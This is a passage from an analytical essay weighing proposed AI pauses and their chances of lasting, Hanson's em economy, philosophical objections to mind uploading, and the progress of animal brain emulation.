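| Yearly chance of collapse | Average length of halt | Survives 25 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 61% | 45% |
| 5% | 20 years | 29% | 14% |
| 10% | 10 years | 8% | 2% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Treaties to limit nuclear weapons have lasted for half a century, but nuclear weapons, unlike AI, offer no commercial profit. At 5%, finishing the method one year sooner would raise the chance of success by about one and a half percentage points, and so would making the halt last one year longer. Benson-Tilsen uses this to argue that people who campaign for a pause should also fund enhancement.

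The *FAQ* uses yearly rates of 5% and 10% for something else, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year. At 5%, making the world safe in 40 years rather than 50 reduces the risk by about 5 percentage points, and at 10% by about 1. This is a fair reason for a donor to spend some money on slow methods even if AGI will probably come first, but it doesn't make enhanced people likely to come first. At 5% a year, AGI has an 87% chance of arriving within those 40 years.

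A constant yearly risk of collapse is also a simplification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued during a halt, the requirement would fall by a factor of nearly 60,000 in ten years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The risk would then rise over time, which is why the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence.

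Hardware could raise or lower the risk. A commenter under *AI 2040* warns that if factories keep making better chips during a shutdown, the race will be much faster when it restarts. Other commenters want governments to dismantle the advanced chip factories, and one estimates that rebuilding them and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years. If it took ten, a halt would have to last only 15 years to give enhanced children the 25 they need. At a 5% yearly risk of the halt collapsing, the chance of getting those 25 years rises from 29% to 47%.

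### The halts on offer

The MIRI draft is the only leading proposal that could last long enough. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need official approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top AI chips outside a monitored site. The halt would have no end date and could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include many years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence.

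Scher and colleagues think five years would help but might not be enough. They also admit that the agreement might fail if a country doesn't join or a member government runs a secret project. As they wrote in 2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so a child born in 2030 would be ten when it arrived. Thomas Larsen, one of the paper's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

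Plan A also slows AI development without stopping it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Even the smartest teenager would grow up in a world where AI already did most of the thinking.

Dario Amodei opposes a general pause and proposes much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines legislation for the leading AI companies that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. About a hundred consecutive 90-day waits would add up to 25 years.

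### Why Plan A leaves enhancement out

Plan A also sketches a complete shutdown, called Plan S, which some supporters would like to last more than 25 years. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why even Plan S never mentions human enhancement. One author replied that the shorter scenarios contain less detail and that the subject makes people angry, so it would have to be important to be included. The author didn't think it was, because better public debate and reliable lie detectors could also prepare the world for superintelligence, and enhanced children might race to build it faster.

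The reader thought these alternatives were much weaker. The reader argued that nobody could discuss the dangers of superintelligence if everyone's IQ were 3 standard deviations lower, so a world where everyone's IQ was 3 standard deviations higher would probably have options that no one can now imagine. The reader suspected that the disagreement was really about alignment, which might be as far beyond present researchers as a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. If so, a long shutdown would be pointless unless people used the time to become smarter.

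The two then discovered that the author had been forecasting for a small group of "super genius kids", while the reader meant most of humanity. The author called it almost impossible to raise the whole population by 3 standard deviations within 30 years, and unlikely even in 60 years with AI banned. The author thought most people would not change their minds about the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up, and these people's own children would then take another generation to grow up. Even if everything went extremely quickly, that would take "40ish years".

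The author is probably right about the whole population. But Benson-Tilsen's plan needs only enough children to produce some hundreds of exceptional researchers, who could start work when the first generation grew up. A few people would be enhanced first, and widespread enhancement would follow a generation or more later if the public accepted it.

The author also pointed out that people with high IQs seem more likely than others to be working towards superintelligence, citing the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is the best evidence against the plan, because it concerns what very intelligent people do. It isn't decisive, since these companies recruit for intelligence and would have clever staff whatever most clever people thought about superintelligence. Nobody in the discussion made the comparison needed, which is between equally intelligent people inside and outside the companies.

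Another reader asked why a decade with powerful AI wouldn't produce a way to enhance adults, through gene editing, implants or emulation. One author replied that they didn't expect brain–computer interfaces to add 3 or 4 standard deviations, and would probably have written a different scenario otherwise. The writer of a second reply hadn't looked into interfaces much, but thought it plausible that they should play a bigger role earlier in the story. AI could greatly shorten the search for an adult treatment, but it can't make children grow up faster. So if Plan A went ahead, anyone who became much smarter before 2040 would almost certainly be an adult.

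## Only a few minds are uploaded, and they are copied

Uploading might never spread from a few people to many as genetic enhancement could, because an employer who needs another upload can copy an existing one instead of scanning another person. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Sandberg's price curves, describes an economy in which billions of whole brain emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Most of these ems are copies of about a thousand people. Hanson expects this economy to begin within roughly a century.

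Hanson's forecast depends on his assumptions that cheap emulation arrives before any other kind of AI is even halfway to human ability, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign an em beyond some limited tweaks. If the last assumption were wrong and engineers could freely redesign ems, it would hardly matter whose brain they started from.

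### From one scan to a billion workers

The incentive to scan few people comes from the difference between two costs. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a paper on the value of simulated lives, notes that scanning one brain and copying it N times should take fewer resources than scanning N brains. Say a project scans K people at a cost of S each and makes N working copies at a cost of c each. The average worker then costs

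c + S × K/N.

If a scan costs $1 billion and a thousand scanned people are copied to make a billion workers, scanning adds $1,000 to the cost of each worker. If every worker came from a separate brain, scanning would add $1 billion.

Employers would want to copy the most productive people they could get. Today, a firm that wants the best programmer has to outbid every other firm for that person's time. With ems, every firm could have a copy of the same programmer, so the ten-thousandth best would have little to offer. Hanson expects typical ems to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and to work perhaps twelve hours a day. If suitability for em jobs followed a bell curve, the top thousand of eight billion people, or one in eight million, would all be at least 5.2 standard deviations above the mean.

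Training gets cheaper for the same reason. Hanson told Gizmodo that a company could train one em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies, all good lawyers.

Copying then drives down wages. Suppose the hardware for one em lawyer rents for $1 an hour and clients will pay $200 an hour for advice. Each new copy brings in $199 an hour more than it costs, so copying continues, and the growing supply of lawyers pushes the fee down. A clan, Hanson's word for all the copies of one person, could keep its fee high by limiting its numbers, but only if it had no rivals. He thinks a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds would provide enough competition to bring almost all wages down to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, or about $4 an hour for the lawyer. In a passage from the book that Econlib quotes, he adds that firms would hire more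 lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

Biological people couldn't live on such wages. Hanson expects most of them to retire comfortably on their investments in the em economy, but people without investments wouldn't have that income.

Hanson estimates that the economy would double every month or so, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make other equipment. If a thousand people were each scanned once and the em population doubled monthly, it would reach a billion in 20 months without another scan. Someone who waited a year to see how the first uploads turned out would join a population that had already grown 4,000-fold. The established clans would have reputations and contacts by then, and Hanson expects them to discriminate against less common clans. Waiting could therefore ruin a person's chances of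 founding a clan, though it makes sense for someone who only wants to live as software.

### How few is "few"?

Hanson writes in the book's *Introduction* that most ems would descend from "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs", but in an interview with Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he put the number at "a few hundred". He added that he was already too old to have a chance of starting a successful clan.

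*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, reports that only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, will be uploaded at all. Hanson's scenario doesn't support so strong a claim, because few people are copied in it but there is no firm limit on how many are scanned. He writes in his summary of the book that the thousand most productive clans will receive most of the wages, which leaves room for any number of smaller clans. A million people could be uploaded and live on their savings without ever finding an employer who wanted a second copy.

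Other writers expect few emulations of any kind, including copies. In Sandberg's model, when computing is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars' worth of hardware can support at most one emulation. Electricity might also be scarce. In most runs of the model, each emulation needs far more power than a living brain, and in some the first emulation needs more electricity than the world produced at the time he wrote. Binder argues in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* that employers would do better with purpose-built AI. If so, there would also be few copies.

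In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that a small ruling elite of upgraded humans might come to treat everyone else as colonial Europeans treated Africans. He expects the benefits of upgrading to spread less widely than vaccines did. Twentieth-century governments paid for mass medicine partly because they needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers, and they lose that motive once machines can fight and work. This argument is stronger for treatments that states pay for than for the products Kurzweil has in mind, which companies sell at falling prices.

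The number of people uploaded is therefore weak evidence of who holds power. Hanson's ems may be copies of a thousand exceptional people, but most ems work long hours and earn barely enough to live on. Harari's elite would be few and powerful even if nobody were uploaded.

### Who would go first

Hanson expects that the first people scanned will be at the peak of their careers, and that the scan will destroy their brains. These people have more to lose than almost anyone, so it might be easier to recruit people who are already dying, though illness may have damaged their brains.

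A shortage of volunteers wouldn't stop the scenario, because it needs so few of them. If only one person in a thousand were willing, that would still be eight million people. The best thousand of them would be at least 3.7 standard deviations above the mean on the same bell curve, instead of 5.2, which would make them less impressive than Hanson's ems but still very able. Copying the file from a scan doesn't kill anyone, so further copies would need no more volunteers.

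Early scans would also be expensive, as Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation suggests. Hanson thinks the order in which the technologies mature affects how many people take part. He expects people to see the transition coming if either computing or scanning matures last, but he expects it to be broad if computing is last and narrow if scanning is last, with the first people scanned gaining an advantage. The narrow transition fits Sandberg's remark about using a few brains as templates. But Hanson's forecast doesn't depend on scans being scarce, because the labour market can keep the number of people who are copied small even when scanning is easy.

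Some researchers would deliberately keep the first group small. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing the first person to upload to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves", because they think the first upload will inevitably become superintelligent. They would select this person much as NASA chose its first astronauts. Candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65, competent in some field of research, and could change their minds during a long preparation. The project's researchers and their families could not apply, since they might feel pressure to volunteer. The Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from donating DNA for a similar reason. The ideal candidate would be happy, averse to conflict, and motivated more by benevolence and concern for humanity than by power.

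Employers in Hanson's market would choose differently. They would select for output, so an aversion to conflict would help a candidate only if it made them more productive. The argument of Feygin and colleagues also depends on the first upload keeping its lead. If rival projects can scan people with other values a few months later, choosing the first person carefully achieves very little unless that upload becomes superintelligent at once. This is unlikely if, as Hanson assumes, nobody can usefully redesign an em's mind.

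Whoever owns the first working emulation might control what follows. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that humans will at first decide which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies wake up. An owner could refuse to scan anyone else, or charge whatever it liked. But it would keep its monopoly only as long as its computer security held, because an emulation is a file, and a thief who copied it would have a workforce of equal quality. Hanson expects most ems to live in fear of "mind theft".

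### Uploading open to anyone

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, imagines a more open result from much the same technology. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he says that *The Age of Em* inspired much of the essay, but he finds the book overly specific and doesn't expect the real future to have much in common with it. In an example story from a companion piece, Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a company offers uploading at a modest price to any adult who wants it, and a few tens of thousands of people make digital copies of themselves. The law treats the copies as full persons. They take jobs, marry, have digital children and copy themselves, until they far outnumber biological people.

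| | Hanson's scenario | Karnofsky's story |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the originals | Mostly the labour market | Anyone who wants a copy |
| What happens to the person scanned | The first scans kill them | They live on, and can email their copy |
| When someone may make another copy | Whenever it earns more than its hardware costs | When it has a guarantee of a reasonably long life |
| Regulation | Light | Full legal rights from the start |
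| What makes the science possible | Continued progress over about a century | Advanced AI, perhaps within a few decades |

Whether people survive the scan probably makes the biggest difference to how many would want it. Karnofsky's customers risk very little because they survive and go home. Scanning still destroys the brain, so his scenario would require either customers willing to die or a scanner that leaves the brain intact.

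The legal rules make the biggest difference to copying. Most of Hanson's ems at any moment are "spurs", copies that do a task of a few hours and then end or retire to a very slow speed. In Karnofsky's story, a digital person starts with a contract to keep running until at least 100 years after their original's birth, and later copies need a similar guarantee. For a copy of a 40-year-old, that means 60 years, or about 526,000 hours. Karnofsky allows copies to retire at slow speed. At a thousandth of normal speed, those hours would cost as much as 526 hours at full speed. A spur that worked for ten hours before retiring would then cost more than fifty times as much as one without the guarantee. Temporary workers would become a luxury, and productive clans would lose much of their advantage.

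Karnofsky assumed a modest price for simplicity. In a footnote, he says he actually expects uploading to start off very expensive and become cheap very quickly because of an explosion in productivity. In the main essay, that explosion comes largely from digital people copying themselves. So his full forecast probably includes a phase in which copies of a small number of early customers do the work that makes uploading affordable for the rest. Even the tens of thousands in his story are fewer than one person in 100,000.

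Karnofsky also worries about rule by a few. Whoever controls the software of a virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever its leadership was about to change. Digital people don't age, so a dictator could stay in power for as long as the computers ran. Hanson relies on competition between cities and clans to limit such power. Karnofsky relies on legal rights written before the technology arrives, and he thinks how the first digital communities are set up could irreversibly decide the outcome.

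### Robots, slaves and monthly doubling

Caplan accepts that employers would copy very few people, but doubts Hanson's account of which people they would choose. On Econlib (2016), he asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans. If they were, what economists know about ordinary workers would be a poor guide to how ems behave.

In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them by comparison with people today. His answer is fair about hard work, but it is less relevant to what happens when employers can choose one person in eight million and then test a thousand tweaks.

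Caplan also expects ems to begin as slaves, because most people and most legal systems wouldn't regard them as human. Hanson doesn't rule this out, but he points out that most people in history were not slaves, and that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. Nobody uses torture to motivate today's few hundred most productive people. His book adds that owning an em would bring little profit if its wage barely covered its hardware. But a wage "within a factor of four" of the hardware cost could still make ownership very profitable. If an em earned $4 an hour on hardware that cost $1 an hour, an owner who took the whole wage would keep $3.

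They also disagree about speed. Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim" and thinks obstacles as ordinary as zoning laws could prevent it. Hanson answers that similar obstacles delayed farming and industry without stopping them, and that the first city to remove them might quickly dominate the world.

Caplan uses the same fast timetable to estimate the risk to biological humans. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single calendar year would be about 40%, because ems would live through millennia in that time. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" of a safe retirement, not a guarantee. The risk would be much lower at Binder's limit of five times human speed, where a thirty-year em generation would last six calendar years and the yearly chance would fall below 0.1%.

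### AI that owes nothing to brains

Hanson's forecast now faces a much bigger problem than any of Caplan's objections. Hanson expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, and the em economy to double many times before AI caught up. But language models already do much skilled work, and no one has yet successfully emulated even a worm.

Hanson has bet on his view. Barnett, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, asked Metaculus users whether ems would arrive before AGI built from scratch. In the autumn of 2024, 71 forecasters put Hanson's chance of winning at 3%. They gave him a 1% chance of winning another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. OpenAI passed that figure well before the deadline, which is some evidence that Hanson underestimates how quickly AI becomes useful.

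Hanson has become less confident in the scenario but has not abandoned it. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview given about ten years after the book came out, he said that ems are "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but he still saw a "substantial chance" that they would be the first to reach human level. He also said he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, a longer wait for the em era than he had hoped. In his 2026 talk *The Age of EM*, he presented the scenario again under its original title.

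Ems can still come first only if AI slows down a lot. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson discussed full human-level AI taking another 60 to 90 years, and a pause in innovation that might last several centuries. If Sandberg's median date is about right, such a long wait for AI would give brain emulation time to catch up. But a wait that long is hard to square with the present pace of AI, and a long pause in innovation would presumably delay emulation too.

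Hanson's other defence is that if the future is important enough to have a hundred books about it, a scenario with even a 1% chance deserves one of them. This is a good reason to have written *The Age of Em*, but a chance that low is also a reason not to plan around the scenario.

If AI takes the jobs first, employers will copy the best AI systems instead of uploaded people, and Hanson's reason for expecting a few heavily copied originals will no longer apply. The remaining customers would be people who want to be uploaded themselves. They would have no use for a copy of somebody more productive, so each of them would need their own brain scanned.

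## Uploading is a century away or cannot be done

People who want to upload themselves, rather than employ copies of somebody else, hope to stay alive. Sceptics give three reasons to doubt that uploading would achieve this. The science may be too immature for anyone to say when uploading will work. A computer model of a brain may have no experiences. Or the model may be conscious but a new person, so the original person dies and a copy lives on. Critics often combine these claims into "uploading is impossible", but someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

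### Too early to date

Dobromir Rahnev, a neuroscientist who studies perception, fully expects uploading to happen eventually. But in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), he writes that he would be "shocked" if it worked within 100 years, though it might within 200. Another neuroscientist, Michael Graziano, writes in *How Close Are We to Uploading Our Minds?* that it is possible in theory but probably hundreds of years away. Even Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who promotes preserving brains for later uploading, thought it was probably centuries away, though he was virtually certain it could be done, Shermer reported in *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* (2016).

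Rahnev thinks researchers may have a complete map of the human brain in a few decades, but that they would still have to model how neurons change, and that no one knows how detailed the model must be. The upload would also need simulated senses, including hunger and a heartbeat. Rahnev points out that sensory deprivation is a form of torture, and he expects even small distortions to cause serious mental harm.

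He considers two shortcuts. The first is to learn how the brain produces thoughts and build only the essential parts, just as a manufacturer who understands cars can build one without scanning another. Scientists are very far from understanding the brain this well. The second is to replace neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, but scientists can't yet replace even one.

The first shortcut won't work because researchers don't know how brains produce thoughts, but Sandberg and Bostrom's plan doesn't require that knowledge. Rahnev's stronger points are that neurons keep changing and that the necessary level of detail is unknown, because the plan can't work until researchers settle both issues.

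Six researchers at an MIT brain research centre gave their views in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* in 2026, but none gave a date for a human upload. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping the brain's wiring, said the field has no agreed standard for a "good enough" emulation. Some researchers think recordings of activity would suffice, while others insist that the emulation must model the biophysics accurately. Another student, Davy Deng, pointed out that biologists have the complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm and still can't emulate the worm. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves, but nobody can make such recordings in a human.

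Ila Fiete, a professor at the institute, was more hopeful. Early studies have worked out what individual neurons do by combining a wiring diagram with knowledge of the circuit's function. She doubts only that this method will extend easily to the whole brain, because nobody knows exactly what most of its circuits do.

Sceptical forecasts can also be wrong. A passage quoted in the blog post *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) gave a "wild guess" that it would be centuries before anyone could map the connections of a whole human brain. The best map at the time covered 1,700 synapses. Ten years later, researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 500 million synapses, roughly 300,000 times as many. A human brain has roughly 300,000 times as many again. The field therefore achieved about half the necessary doublings in a decade,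 and Rahnev's estimate of a "few decades" for the rest now looks reasonable.

If the science is too immature for anyone to predict when uploading will arrive, that undermines a forecast of 2145 as much as one of 2045. Immaturity is a reason to spread the probability over a wide range of dates, including early ones. Someone who would be shocked by success within a century needs much more confidence than that, and none of the stated reasons justifies it.

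Neuroscientists' long timelines may also assume that people do the research. Take a programme that needs 200 years at today's pace, with 5% of that time spent on unavoidable waiting. If AI does everything else 200 times faster, the formula from the discussion of AGI gives

200 × (0.05 + 0.95/200) ≈ 11 years.

So a neuroscientist who expects two centuries of work and an AI forecaster who expects uploading in the 2040s could agree completely about the neuroscience. Rahnev expects spectacular improvements in AI but doesn't say how much time they would save.

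A late date also doesn't rule out uploading for everyone alive today. If a preserved brain keeps the structure that an emulation needs, it can be stored for 200 years as easily as 20.

### Consciousness and living tissue

*Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) lists "mindclones", software avatars that are supposed to be conscious, as currently "Available in unconscious formats". Sceptics who think uploading cannot be done believe that even a perfect emulation of a brain would be unconscious.

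Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. The philosopher John Searle held that it depends on biology, arguing that a sequence of water pipes could be organised like a brain yet would surely feel nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers replies in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that a mass of 100 billion neurons does feel something, which seems just as strange.

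The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), gives a more developed reason to think that life matters. A brain has no direct access to the world, so it guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses as new signals arrive. It also guesses the body's internal state, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and uses these guesses to keep the body alive. On Seth's account, emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they usually feel good or bad. The regulation extends to single cells, each of which keeps rebuilding itself through its own metabolism. Software, by contrast, is separate from the chips it runs on and does nothing to keep them in existence.

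Seth says he has no conclusive argument for this view. An emulation with a simulated body would also predict and regulate a heart rate, so the last step of his argument needs a reason why regulating real chemistry produces feelings and regulating simulated chemistry doesn't. He answers that a simulation of something usually isn't the thing itself, as when a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet.

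Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, uses the same rainstorm example to argue the other side. He agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Simulation preserves only the properties that depend solely on organisation, and the rainstorm can't show whether consciousness is one of them.

Seth also sees a contradiction in wanting an extremely detailed emulation. He argues that if the fine biological detail matters, that suggests something other than computation matters too. This doesn't follow, because engineers may need to model a chemical for its effect on when a neuron fires, and a program can calculate that effect. Including the detail takes more computing power, but the chemical itself may not have to be present.

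### Replacing one neuron at a time

Chalmers starts his main argument for functionalism by assuming that functionalism is false. He imagines a robot made of silicon chips that has exactly the same organisation as a person. Each chip does the job of one neuron, with the same possible states and the same responses to its neighbours. He also supposes that the robot feels nothing, because silicon is the wrong material.

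We can imagine a series of systems between the person and the robot. In the first, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, using tiny converters to deal with the surrounding chemistry. In the second, they replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly. They continue until no neurons are left. Every system in the series behaves identically, because each new part does what the old one did.

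The person is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. The robot is at the same game but experiences nothing, so experience must have stopped somewhere in the series.

If consciousness stopped suddenly as chips replaced neurons, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Surgeons could then switch back and forth between that neuron and its chip, making a whole field of experience disappear and return. They could also replace the neuron piece by piece, until the difference between being conscious and not came down to a few molecules. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.

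If experience faded, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees pale pink where the original person saw bright red, and feels a mild twinge instead of a headache. He still exclaims at the vivid uniforms and complains about his throbbing head, because his behaviour hasn't changed. He is conscious, rational and paying attention, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience would stay the same throughout. He says the argument makes this conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it.

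The philosopher Ned Block thinks the replacement argument begs the question, as Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). If experience depends on the material, it would change during the replacement, and a person can undergo a change in experience without noticing it. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar point against a variant in which control switches between the brain and a silicon duplicate. The front of the brain would receive the same signal back either way, so introspection could miss a real difference.

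Joe is therefore possible. But scientists learn about consciousness largely by asking people what they experience. If Joe exists, those answers become unreliable once someone has enough chips in their head, and no other test could replace them.

A different objection is that nobody could ever make the chips. Seth describes several features of neurons that would be hard to copy. Some spikes seem to protect the cell from harmful by-products of its metabolism, so an exact replacement might need a metabolism too. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, passes freely through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. If no silicon part can do a neuron's job, the series of replacements cannot begin. Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this is compatible with Chalmers's principle, because organisation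 could be all that matters even if only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation.

Engineers can test this claim, unlike the claim about feelings. If software can't reproduce what neurons do, emulations will behave wrongly and none will ever work. If software can approximate the nitric oxide and the waste products well enough, perhaps with the thousandfold increase in computing power that the roadmap's level 6 requires, emulations will work, and only the claim that they feel nothing will remain.

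### What a working emulation would settle

If Seth is right about consciousness but wrong about what chips can do, every date in Sandberg's and Schons's forecasts could still prove correct. The emulation would talk, learn and pass any behavioural test. The employers in Hanson's scenario could copy it a billion times without noticing a problem. But nobody would have been enhanced, and destructive scanning would kill the person scanned.

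Most experts think this unlikely. The survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) found a median estimate of 90% that conscious computers are possible in principle, and Seth himself calls the biological view a minority one. But even if computers can be conscious, a particular upload may not be. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a stricter functionalism, under which two systems can behave and describe themselves identically but differ in experience if their relevant internal structure differs. Even a committed functionalist would therefore have reason to refuse an emulation that only imitates the person well.

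Seth doesn't rule out artificial consciousness either. He thinks it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. If he is right, a conscious upload would need hardware of that kind, and the forecasts based on ordinary computers give no date for it.

The brain may also need a body. Caitlin Lienkaemper, another of the McGovern researchers, accepts that a detailed simulation of a brain could in theory be conscious, but says "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts". Functionalists can answer part of this objection by proposing to emulate a body and its surroundings too. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether a generic body would be enough or whether the emulation would need the original body's biochemistry.

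The argument for giving an emulated brain a generic body is that people remain themselves after losing a limb or having an artificial device take over from the inner ear. Head transplants are a more extreme case. In 1970, the neurosurgeon Robert White transplanted a monkey's head onto another monkey's body, where it lived for several hours. Some people call a human head transplant a body transplant, because they assume the person goes wherever the brain goes. An emulated brain would still have to adapt to a generic body, which requires getting the update rules right.

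Nobody could directly check whether an upload was conscious, but Chalmers expects people to stop worrying once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He is probably right about public opinion. However, people would stop worrying even if the uploads were not conscious, because an accurate emulation of someone who was keen on uploading would still praise it.

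### The original and the copy

The third objection applies even if uploads are fully conscious. An identical twin could match a person molecule for molecule and have the same experiences, but if someone killed the person, the twin's survival would not save them. Two beings can therefore have the same organisation without being the same person.

Chalmers turns this into an argument about a man called Dave. A scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming him, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the original. He keeps Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave is a new person with Dave's memories. If the scanner had destroyed the brain, the file and the computer would be exactly the same, so it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. If it can't, destructive uploading kills the person being uploaded.

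One way to resist is to adopt a closest-continuer theory, which says that a person survives as whatever later being is most closely connected to them. Dave then survives as BioDave if BioDave exists, and otherwise as DigiDave. Awkwardly, this makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happened to a body in another room. Other philosophers resist by saying that a life can branch, and that Dave survives as both.

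Hayworth (2010) defends a strong version of the psychological view in *Killed by bad philosophy*. He argues that the self is the pattern of a brain's circuits, so anyone who refuses uploading because it "only makes a copy" dies because of a philosophical mistake. Some medical evidence supports him. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient later wakes up with their memories, so survival evidently doesn't require continuous brain activity. But the patient still has the same brain, so the operation doesn't show that the pattern would be enough for the person to survive without it.

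The choice of theory determines which procedures a person could survive, assuming that the upload is conscious.

| View of identity | Scan destroys the brain | Scan leaves the brain intact | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dies | Survives in the body only | Dies |
| Psychological, with branching | Survives | Survives as both | Survives |
| Closest continuer | Survives as the upload | Survives in the body only | Survives |
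| Selective optimism | Dies | Survives in the body only | Survives |

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber defends the view that people can survive gradual replacement of the brain but not scanning and copying. In Chalmers's version of gradual replacement, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. He never loses consciousness and there is never a second Dave, so it seems odd to say that he died in any particular month.

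Critics of the distinction ask what happens if the engineers replace the whole brain faster, in a day or even a second. A very fast replacement looks much like a destructive scan, and if a person survives the slow version, it is hard to name the speed at which they would die instead. The selective optimist can answer that the border is vague, as many borders are, or that survival depends on whether each new part works alongside the old ones for a while.

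Gradual replacement also only postpones the problem. Once Dave is software, somebody will eventually want to back him up or move him to a newer computer. That means copying a file and deleting the original, which is what he had hoped to avoid.

Gradual replacement would probably also arrive much later than destructive scanning. Replacing one per cent of the brain's 86 billion neurons each month means replacing about 330 every second for more than eight years, and nobody can yet replace one. The procedure would need something like Kurzweil's robots in the capillaries. Schons's and Sandberg's dates don't apply to someone who would accept only this procedure, because those forecasts assume that engineers will scan dead tissue.

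### Who would still choose it

Even people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival disagree about whether an emulation would continue the person's experience. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) found answers ranging from confidence that it would to confidence that it would not. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but says he would hesitate to undergo it himself.

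The doubts matter most to people with a lot to lose. Let p be the chance that the upload is conscious, and q the chance that, if so, it is the same person. Someone who cares only about expected years of life should accept a destructive scan if

p × q × L > R,

where L is how long the upload would run and R is how long they would otherwise live. Take a person who puts p at 90% and q at 50%, and expects the upload to run for 100 years. The left side comes to 45 years. A healthy adult with 50 years left should refuse, while a patient with one year left should accept even if the combined chance were only 2%. Few people would gamble their lives on an average, so healthy volunteers would probably want much better odds than this.

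The customers Karnofsky describes avoid this gamble because their scan leaves the brain intact. On three of the four views in the table, though, the person scanned would still be mortal and no more intelligent than before.

Some of the practical risks are worse if the optimists are right that a person would wake up as the upload. An upload runs on a computer that somebody else may control, and that person may not care about its interests. Anyone who expects to wake up as the upload therefore has to worry about being trapped there, while people who expect it to be a stranger might only pity it.

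## How far brain emulation has got in worms, flies, mice and humans

The best evidence about how hard brain emulation is comes from animals with much smaller brains than ours. To emulate each animal's brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its neurons' activity, and a model built from the two. They have made the most progress on the maps.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
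|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All of it, in several animals | About half | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | All of it, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Activity in parts of the brain |
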